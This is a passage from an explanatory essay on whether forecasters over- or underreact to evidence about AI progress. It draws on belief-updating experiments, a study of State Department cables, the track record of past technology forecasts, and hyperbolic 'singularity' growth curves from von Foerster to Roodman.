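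People also have trouble combining signals. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues reported that participants paid too little attention to how many signals they had received. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein argue that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If a break has a 2 percent chance beforehand, one sign that is 9 times as likely with a break as without one raises the chance to 16 percent, and a second such sign raises it to 62 percent. The 62 percent figure is correct only if the signs are independent. Two AI laboratories that succeed with the same technique on the same test provide less evidence than two independent signs would.

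According to Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, the weak-and-strong pattern depends on people neglecting a single feature of the evidence. When they neglect several, they can overreact to both weak and strong signals. Readers of AI news might miss many features, such as who chose the test and how many attempts the system had, so they could also overreact to strong evidence.

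### Investors and professional forecasters

Economists have found both errors among people who forecast for a living or have money at stake. Stock markets as a whole fluctuate more than seems justified, and many economists attribute this to overreaction. Yet after a company announces surprising earnings, its share price tends to keep drifting in the direction of the surprise, as if investors had at first reacted too little. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that one earnings report is strong evidence about a company's near future, but even a series of good reports is fairly weak evidence about its long-run prospects.

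Surveys of professional forecasters mostly show overreaction, as Bastianello and Imas (2025) note in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*. When an economic or financial figure has recently risen, forecasters tend to overestimate how much of the rise will continue. They overreact more when they forecast further ahead and when changes in the figure tend to fade. Underreaction is more common in shorter forecasts and for figures whose changes tend to last.

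Forecasts of AGI share features with both groups. They usually look many years ahead, which makes overreaction more likely. But advances in AI tend to last, since developers rarely lose an ability they have learned to build, and this makes underreaction more likely. The surveys do not show which effect would be stronger.

People may also have good reasons to discount very strong news. Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Huge If True*, studied nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by American companies. Share prices responded much less, in proportion, to large surprises than to small ones. Investors do not know exactly how earnings translate into a company's value. If earnings beat expectations by as much as the whole share price, it is more plausible that the figure is a poor guide to value than that the company is suddenly worth many times more.

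Graeber and colleagues found that the difference was larger for companies that were harder to value. If investors had misjudged those companies, their prices should have corrected later, but the researchers found no sign of an additional correction. This makes it less clear that the investors were underreacting. In the card experiments, a weak response to strong evidence was an error because people knew exactly what was in each deck. But when people don't know how informative a result is, the fact that it is large can be a reason to doubt it.

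### New AI systems as signals

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI progress has moved to a faster trend. A developer then releases a system that beats the record on a familiar test. If this would happen in 90 percent of quarters on the old trend and 99 percent on the faster one, a new record is only 1.1 times as likely after a break, and the forecaster should raise the probability of a break from 2 percent to 2.2 percent. If the system instead does something that would happen in 5 percent of quarters on the old trend and 45 percent on the faster one, the forecaster should raise the probability to about 16 percent.

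The experiments suggest that people will overreact to a routine record and underreact to a more surprising result. A forecaster who moves from 2 percent to 6 percent has overreacted if the result was a routine record and underreacted if it was the more surprising one. An observer who saw only the revision could not tell which error the forecaster had made.

The same AI result can also be stronger evidence for one forecast than for another. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, that is strong evidence about its ability to do mathematics, but weaker evidence about when employers will have automated all human labour, which also depends on robots, costs and law. Someone who brings both forecasts forward by the same number of years has probably misjudged at least one of them.

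AI forecasters have a harder task than Massey and Wu's participants, who knew how often change happened and how informative each ball was. Forecasters know neither. Researchers disagree about how many past advances count as breaks in the trend, and a high test score may mean only that the system saw similar questions in training. Forecasters may also have a stake in the answer. Massey and Wu suggest that a retailer with many shops might be slower to recognise a shift to online selling than a company that would profit from it. Similarly, an AI company raising money and an academic committed to a rival method could differ in how readily they see a given result as a break in the trend.

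We therefore can't conclude from recency bias alone that AI timelines are too short. It would make forecasters overreact to routine releases, but they could still be underreacting to the few results that were very unlikely under the old trend. Forecasters could make over- and underreaction easier to detect by writing down, before the next systems appear, how likely particular results would be if the old trend continued and if it had broken. Other people could then compare each change in a forecast with the evidence that prompted it.

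## Do people recognise turning points as they live through them?

A forecaster who has said in advance what would count as a break in the trend can tell when one has happened, but it is harder to tell whether the break will matter to later generations. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even someone who knew everything about the present could not know this.

### Danto's Ideal Chronicler

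In *Analytical Philosophy of History*, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records every event as it happens, including other people's thoughts, but does not know the future. In 1618, Protestant nobles threw two of the emperor's officials out of a window of Prague Castle. The chronicler could describe the fall perfectly but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Danto also gives the example of Isaac Newton's birth, which the chronicler could record only as one more birth (see *What did Danto show?*).

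Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one. Most claims that something was a turning point are narrative sentences. Anyone who calls the present a turning point is predicting what later historians will think, and so is anyone who says it will look unremarkable.

Danto's argument rules out certainty about these predictions, but people can still make good guesses. Someone who knew the empire's politics in 1618 might reasonably have expected a long war. We need evidence to find out how often such guesses are right.

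### Two million diplomatic cables

Joseph Risi, Amit Sharma and colleagues (2019) looked for that evidence in 1,952,029 cables that passed between the US State Department and its embassies from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business, such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers treated each cable as a stand-in for an event, and the historians' choice as a measure of whether that event proved historically important.

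Nobody had asked the diplomats which cables would interest historians, so the researchers estimated each cable's importance at the time from 22 labels the diplomats had attached to it. A high secrecy classification raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant the cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Labels for administrative business lowered it. Historians who knew the period set each label's weight by hand.

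The researchers then flagged every cable above a certain score as historic and compared these with the historians' choices. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose. Recall is the share of the historians' choices that the researchers had flagged. Someone who flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, while someone who flags only one obvious case may have the reverse. The F1 score combines the two:

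F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a high score requires both.

When the researchers mixed the historians' choices with an equal number of other cables, the best F1 score was 0.86. It fell to 0.33 with 50 other cables for each chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 in the full archive, which has 1,132 other cables for each chosen one.

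Much of this fall occurs because important cables are rare in the full archive. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of the important cables and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If half the cables are important, 89 percent of the flagged ones will be important. In the full archive, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged cables are important, although the judge is just as perceptive. Turning points are rare too, like breaks in a trend, so even a good judge of them will raise many false alarms.

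The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to approximate Danto's chronicler. They gave it the text of the cables as well as the labels, and trained it on which cables from 1973 to 1978 the historians had chosen. They then tested both methods on the 1979 cables, 168 of which the historians had chosen.

| | Contemporary score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
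| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Recall | 10 percent | 16 percent |

The model did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms, but it still missed most of what the historians chose. One cable it ranked very low came from a review of a policy against hiring gay people. The diplomats had filed it as administrative business, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights, as Danto would have expected.

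Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present" in such results. The 753 false alarms are weak evidence for that. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 score, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. And diplomats who marked a cable as urgent were asking for a quick reply, which is different from predicting that historians would care about it.

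The diplomats' labels were more informative than the low precision suggests. About one in 1,900 of the 1979 cables ended up in the official record, compared with one in 45 of those that the contemporary score marked as important. A cable that seemed important at the time was therefore about 42 times as likely as an average one to be included, though it would still probably be left out.

### From cables to technologies

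Technologies should be easier to judge than diplomatic cables. A diplomat labelled a cable once, usually within hours of the event, whereas people can watch a technology for decades, measure its price and performance, and change their minds. But few of the inventions that somebody has called revolutionary transform society, so false alarms should be common with technologies too.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is the closest equivalent to the cables study for technology. MIT *Technology Review* listed ten "breakthrough" technologies in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and said they would soon profoundly affect the economy and daily life. Funk looked up the sales of these 40 technologies as of about 2015. Four had passed $10 billion a year: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven were too vague to check.

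Funk also found eight technologies the magazine had never listed that took off after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. On these figures, the magazine's precision was 10 percent. Its recall was at most a third, because Funk did not try to find every success the editors had missed.

Funk blames the editors' reliance on university researchers, who most easily thought of the fields they worked in, such as glycomics and metabolomics. The products that succeeded mostly combined existing parts, such as processors, memory and internet connections, once these had become cheap enough. If Funk is right, experts can overrate the advances closest to them and still underrate how much the world is about to change.

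The verdict also depends on when one checks. The 2001 list included natural language processing, which Funk counted among the small markets, with sales of $1 billion to $5 billion. Today's chatbots come out of that field, so anyone who repeated the exercise now would probably count it as one of the magazine's best choices. MIT Technology Review's *The thinking behind the 10 breakthrough technologies* defends the lists in a similar way, saying that the editors are more often too early than wrong.

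### What people expected of earlier technologies

Cave Johnson recognised the telegraph's importance but badly misjudged its business prospects. As a congressman in 1843, he mocked a proposal to fund Samuel Morse's experimental line between Washington and Baltimore by suggesting that half the money go to research into hypnotism. Two years later he was postmaster general and responsible for the line. In his report for 1845, he doubted that it could ever cover its costs, but he urged the government to keep control of the telegraph because it was too powerful to leave in private hands. Congress did not take the advice, and by 1866 a single company, Western Union, dominated a very profitable industry.

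In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau doubted the value of the telegraph, remarking that Maine and Texas might have nothing important to say to each other. The crowds who celebrated the Atlantic cable in 1858 were closer to the truth about its importance, but they celebrated too early. The cable failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866.

Early in 1879 William Preece, a leading engineer at the British Post Office, called the idea of dividing an electric current among many small household lamps an *ignis fatuus*, or false hope. Thomas Edison demonstrated such a system by the end of that year. Preece knew the subject well, but he based his judgement on existing lamps, and Edison's had a much higher resistance.

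Friedrich Engels recognised early that the transmission of electric power was a turning point. In 1883, after a French engineer had sent electric power along a telegraph wire to Munich, Engels wrote to a friend that the discovery would let industry operate far from its source of power. He was largely right about that, but he also expected the discovery to help end the division between town and country. Instead, electric trams, underground railways and lifts allowed cities to grow outwards and upwards.

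Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same contrast in a large set of predictions that Americans made while electricity was spreading. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than anyone else, and specialists had no advantage in their own fields.

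**Nuclear power.** In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Five years later, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and other scientists quickly grasped what this meant. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of extremely powerful new bombs. The letter was right about nearly everything important, though it wrongly suggested that the bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

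Civilian forecasts went wrong in the other direction. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have roughly 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. The forecasters were right about the physics but did not anticipate rising construction costs, slower growth in demand for electricity and public opposition.

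**Space travel.** *The New York Times* ridiculed the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard in 1920 for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, and printed a correction in 1969 as Apollo 11 flew to the Moon. By then many people expected too much of space travel. The airline Pan Am had opened a waiting list for passenger flights to the Moon, which more than 90,000 people joined. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody returned in the next 50 years.

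Satellites changed daily life far more than Moon landings did, and some people foresaw this. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described how three stations in high orbit could relay broadcasts to the whole world, although he thought they would need crews. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how a panel later rated these forecasts. Television broadcasts from satellites directly to homes ranked among the four best, and nuclear explosives for mining among the four worst.

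Uncrewed satellites depended on the transistor, a turning point that most people had missed. When Bell Laboratories announced it in 1948, *The New York Times* gave it a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news. It seemed to be a replacement for the vacuum tube, and nobody could have known that manufacturers would one day put billions of transistors on a single chip.

In several of these cases, people correctly saw that a technology was important but misjudged how society would use it. A handful of well-known cases cannot show how common this is, though Wise's larger sample suggests the same pattern. This suggests that forecasts of what kinds of work AI will be able to do deserve more credence than forecasts of how those abilities will affect jobs, governments or economic growth.

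### How often old forecasts came true

Researchers have tried to measure hit rates instead of relying on anecdotes, but their results range from below 10 percent to almost 90 percent. Much of the variation comes from what each team chose to count.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to assess the 100 innovations Kahn and Wiener had forecast, and they judged that about 45 had arrived by 2000. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener's book as predicting that 90 to 95 would arrive by then. If so, they were extremely overconfident. About 80 percent of their forecasts for computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright's explanation is that computing power was already growing steadily, and its cost falling, when Kahn and Wiener wrote.

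Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts from many sources and also found that those about computers and robots did best. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the project behind that work had checked 310 forecasts at first, and 1,055 after an extension in 2012. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the actual wait was within 30 percent of the predicted wait. For example, an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. By this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts were.

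Kott and Perconti (2018) report a more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. The average grade was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

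The two studies scored forecasts differently, so their results don't show that the military forecasters were five times as good as the long-range forecasters whom Fye and colleagues studied. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even an experimental one. If someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the technology came 15 years early. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention.

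Few reviews of past forecasts count the breakthroughs that forecasters missed. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, did so for an expert panel's 2001 predictions about heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. In 2017, another panel judged that 15 of the 17 predictions were nearly correct or at least pointed in the right direction. It also identified three breakthroughs that the first panel had not predicted.

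A forecast can fail because the event came early, so a low hit rate alone does not show that forecasters expect too much change. Kay (1998) gives one reason to think that Kahn and Wiener's generation did expect too much. He writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone projecting the trends of 1966 in transport, medicines and materials would have anticipated far more than happened, and would have underestimated the pace of change only in electronics. But Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time until an event as often as they underestimated it.

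The "surprisingly early" bias may affect that last result. If the comparison left out predicted events that had not happened, it left out the most extreme cases of expecting change too soon.

Scorers also disagree about what came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were correct. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked a published list that others had cited to support that figure and found that 7 percent were correct. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel was "breathing down our necks", and the first person reached orbit 12 years later. The scorers whose work appears in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) marked his prediction wrong. A reader objected, with some justice, because Heinlein had said only that space travel would come in much less than 50 years.

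Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for reviews that avoided these problems and concluded that little can be learned from the old forecasts. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. A hit rate of 50 percent would be excellent for events informed people had considered very unlikely, but terrible for events they had considered almost certain. Muehlhauser also points out that many forecasters had no reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts.

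Two findings are more reliable than the overall hit rates, because several teams reached them by different methods. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti each found that forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about other technologies. Forecasters have also been better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that experts did best at predicting whether an event would occur, while extrapolating numerical trends worked best for predicting its date.

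AI forecasters can take some encouragement from the record on computing, but most of those successes concerned particular devices or uses, such as computers in business, and the forecasters could extend trends already visible. AGI is a much less specific target, and forecasters disagree about which measurable trend leads to it. A median date for AGI more than ten years away also falls in the range where Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14 percent.

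### Famous failures

Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that look absurd. Readers can't tell from either list how often forecasters were right. Because of the availability heuristic, they may also assume these memorable examples are typical.

People remember absurd predictions because they enjoy repeating them. The 1960 calculation that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 is still famous, as are early promises of thinking machines. Few people remember Hudson Maxim, an inventor of explosives who published technological predictions around 1900, although the magazine Invention & Technology later judged most of them impressively close to the truth. Once a prediction comes true, it can also seem too obvious to deserve credit. The pervasive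 use of computers in business hardly sounds like a prediction now, but the panel that judged *The Year 2000* gave that forecast one of its highest ratings.

Some famous examples of people failing to recognise a turning point never happened. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that everything that could be invented had been invented. Nobody has found a record of the remark, and he described growing numbers of patents in his report for that year.

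The examples people choose also affect which bias they think they see. People who think of underwater cities and holidays on the Moon may conclude that forecasters always expect too much, while those who think of Rutherford's and Preece's doubts may conclude that experts always expect too little. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that forecasts are usually too optimistic but gives mobile phones and computers as exceptions, whose success surprised even some of the people who made them. According to the forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, respectable opinion greatly underestimated what would become possible, while self-described futurists were better at judging what was possible but expected it too soon. This would explain why both kinds of example are so easy to find, but it is the author's impression from reading many old predictions, not a count.

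A fairer method is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. Karnofsky did this with the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who were famous for their stories. He had researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky considers this respectable for people who were mostly guessing, and thinks forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust because more work has gone into them. He had a stake in the answer, since he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

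Luu also tried to avoid cherry-picking by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The three whose predictions were clear enough to score were right 3, 7 and 10 percent of the time. Luu attributes this to their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. People with deep knowledge of a particular industry did much better, but Luu had picked them from memory because their records seemed good.

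Luu's list also has a selection problem. People become well-known futurists partly by making bold predictions, and bold predictions fail more often than cautious ones. The list leaves out careful forecasters who never became famous, so it provides little evidence of how accurate they were. A future study of AI timelines would have the same problem if it included only forecasts that had made headlines.

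## Do growth curves put the singularity close to whoever draws them?

According to Albright, forecasters of computing did better than most because they could extend a trend they already saw. Since 1960, several researchers have extended much longer trends, in the world's population and economy over thousands of years. Their curves reach infinity on a specific date, usually within a century of when they wrote. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and writers on AI have borrowed the word for a period of runaway technological change. The date may reflect a real feature of history, or the method may produce a date close to whenever it is used.

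### Why some curves reach infinity

Exponential growth is growth at a fixed percentage rate. A population growing by 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years, however large it is, and never becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to size. Let *N* be the population, *t* the year and *C* a constant. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*.

The growth rate is *N*/*C*, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. The consequence is easiest to see in 1/*N*, which changes each year by

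d(1/*N*)/d*t* = −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t* = −1/*C*.

Since 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, it must reach zero at some date, *t*<sub>0</sub>, when *N* becomes infinite. The population in any earlier year is

*N* = *C* / (*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*).

The population doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

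Johansen and Sornette (2001) explain in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that a singularity follows if the growth rate rises with any positive power of size, however small, so the rate does not have to rise in strict proportion to size.

No real population can be infinite, so a singularity date is best read as a limit on how long the formula can hold. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), a version of the model that advances in separate steps never reaches infinity.

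### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting and feeding itself. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

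*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a pure hyperbola. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve, and the stated error on the date was five and a half years either way.

Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. According to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked near the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday.

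At the start of 1960 there were 66.87 years left, so the curve gave 179 billion / 66.87<sup>0.99</sup>, or 2.8 billion people. At the start of 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and it gave 26.6 billion.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) dates the curve's failure to around 1993, when population fell below it. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence was already evident in the late 1970s. The growth rates explain the disagreement. On the curve, the rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until the 2026 date, so it was 1.7 percent in 1968 and 2.7 percent in 1990. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that the actual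 rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. By about 1980 the population was growing more slowly than the curve, but the total was still above the curve, which took more than a decade to overtake it. Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have thought the equation was working, although the growth rate had peaked two decades earlier.

The curve failed because people stopped having larger families as they grew richer. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), births fell from 32 per thousand people a year in 1960 to 16 now. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four and another 48 to reach eight. On a hyperbola, the second doubling would have taken half as long.

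When the date arrived, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the article, which proposed halving the birth rate to bring families down to just over two children. At least one reader noticed the equation's omission at once. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found a November 1960 letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote that overpopulation would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted.

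The economist Javier Birchenall called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that this was von Foerster's own point. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster and understood it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model cannot predict a population able to regulate itself. If Rocha is right, von Foerster shouldn't be blamed for the forecast, but anyone who seriously extends a similar curve still has to explain why the feedback will continue.

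Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday and concluded that they reveal more about the worries of their time than about the future. Overpopulation was a worry in 1960, which may explain why von Foerster chose the subject and why newspapers reported it. But he calculated his doomsday year by fitting a curve to two thousand years of population estimates.

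### From population to explosive growth

Von Foerster had suggested only loosely why larger populations should grow faster. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism, which Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, set out step by step:

- **Output.** With a fixed amount of land, output is *TN*<sup>α</sup>, where *T* is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1.
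- **Population.** People multiply until output per person falls to subsistence level. The growth rate of population is then the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − α).
- **Ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore *bN*, where *b* is a constant.

Together these give d*N*/d*t* = *bN*²/(1 − α), which is hyperbolic growth. When the population rises from 10 million to 100 million, its growth rate also rises tenfold, so the yearly increase is a hundred times as large.

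Kremer's model also predicts that while regions were cut off from each other, technology should have advanced faster in the more populous ones. This prediction does not depend on fitting a curve, and Johansen and Sornette note that it matches the differences between Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But this isolation is a problem for any model that treats humanity as one connected population. Korotayev and Malkov answer that most people lived in a belt of societies across Eurasia and North Africa, where inventions such as ironworking spread within a few centuries.

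In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described the history of world output as three exponential periods, based on hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. On this view there is no singularity, but the growth rate could jump again. A hundredfold jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 19 years to about ten weeks. Hanson also plotted the data against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbolic trend would produce.

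Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to a model of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, output almost always becomes infinite eventually, with a median year of 2047 and a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either side. The technical paper, posted in May (Roodman 2026), gives the same median.

For each observation, Roodman also fitted the model to the earlier data and compared its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman takes these runs of errors as evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that the model cannot fully account for the industrial revolution.

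*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Davidson uses the feedback Kremer described to explain both the long acceleration in growth and its end. More output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries develop, broke the link between output and population.

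Supporters of the explosive-growth argument reply that AI could restore hyperbolic growth. If AI systems could do research as well as people, a richer economy could add researchers by buying more computers, without needing a larger population. If the number of researchers is proportional to output, and output's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, then the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which makes growth hyperbolic.

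This requires the supply of researchers to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. Roodman notes that keeping up with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, has become more expensive. AI would also have to do nearly all the work. If each discovery still had to wait for people to run a trial or build a factory, those steps would limit the pace.

Even if the argument is right, we can't infer from it when AI will be able to do research. The feedback could restart in 2030 or in 2130. Roodman's data come from a world in which people had nearly all the ideas, so they contain no direct information about when AI will start having them. An AI forecaster who cites 2047 as independent support for a near timeline has misunderstood what Roodman fitted. Direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be more relevant.

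### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts milestones from the formation of the galaxy to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both use logarithmic scales, on which each step is ten times the last. The points fall close to a straight line, with milestones coming faster towards the present. When critics accused Kurzweil of choosing events to suit the line, he plotted 15 lists compiled by other people and found the same pattern.

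Critics including the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Theodore Modis have questioned such charts, mainly because people may list more events from recent times. Schmidhuber had found his own series of great events, in which the gaps kept halving and the dates converged on about 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might reflect how people remember history, giving roughly equal space to the last century, the several centuries before it and the several millennia before those.

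Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so the events form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes and the series converges on the historian's own present. A historian in 1500 who chose events at the same intervals would have produced a series that converged on 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly argued similarly in 2006 that because Kurzweil's chart measures time back from the present, it would point to "now" in whatever year someone drew it.

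This objection applies to all 15 lists, since their compilers lived at about the same time and could all have favoured recent events, as people did in James Liu's surveys of world history. Researchers could test it by comparing modern lists with ones compiled around 1800. If the old lists include many eighteenth-century milestones that modern compilers leave out, memory accounts for at least some of the acceleration.

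Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, also argued that natural growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which accelerates at first and then levels off. The early part of such a curve can look like the approach to a singularity. These arguments don't rule out that change has accelerated, but the chart would look much the same if it hadn't. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from projections of computing power.

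### Does the date recede?

Estimates of population and output are less vulnerable to this objection because nobody chooses which people to count. Curves fitted to them can still put the singularity close to whoever draws them. If the method always placed the singularity a fixed number of years ahead, the predicted date would move a year later with each year that passed, whereas a real date would stay the same whenever the curve was fitted.

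The table leaves out Hanson's 2050, a date chosen for a plot. Johansen and Sornette report a fit by the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale and colleagues to the dates of economic crises in Western history, and the table includes it. Johansen and Sornette have two entries because they fitted population first with a plain curve and then with one that oscillates around the trend.

| Fit and year of publication | Last data | Date predicted | Years after publication | Years after last data |
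|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population (1960) | 1958 | 2026 | 66 | 68 |
| Korotayev and Malkov, population (2012) | 1973 | 2014 | 2 | 41 |
| Korotayev and Malkov, output (2012) | 1973 | 2005 | −7 | 32 |
| Nottale and colleagues, crises (2000) | 1975 | 2080 | 80 | 105 |
| Johansen and Sornette, population, plain (2001) | 1998 | 2078 | 77 | 80 |
| Johansen and Sornette, population, oscillating (2001) | 1998 | 2052 | 51 | 54 |
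| Roodman, output (2020) | 2019 | 2047 | 27 | 28 |

Korotayev and Malkov were explaining the period up to 1973, not forecasting, so the distance from their last data is the more useful figure.

The predicted date moved 21 years in the 60 years between von Foerster's fit and Roodman's, which matches neither possibility. But the two fits use different quantities, and the date also depends heavily on the formula. Korotayev and Malkov fitted their population data with a simple hyperbola and with a formula in which population depends on the square of the time left before the singularity. The first formula put the singularity in 2014 and the second put it in 2065, although both accounted for more than 99.5 percent of the variation. For output, the same two formulas gave 1987 and 2005.

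Fits to the same quantity with similar formulas make a fairer comparison. For population, the squared formula put the singularity in 2065 with data up to 1973, and Johansen and Sornette's plain curve, which has almost the same exponent, put it in 2078 with data up to 1998. The date moved 13 years later as the data advanced 25 years. For output, the date moved from 2005 with data up to 1973 to 2047 with data up to 2019. That shift of 42 years in 46 is close to what an artefact would produce.

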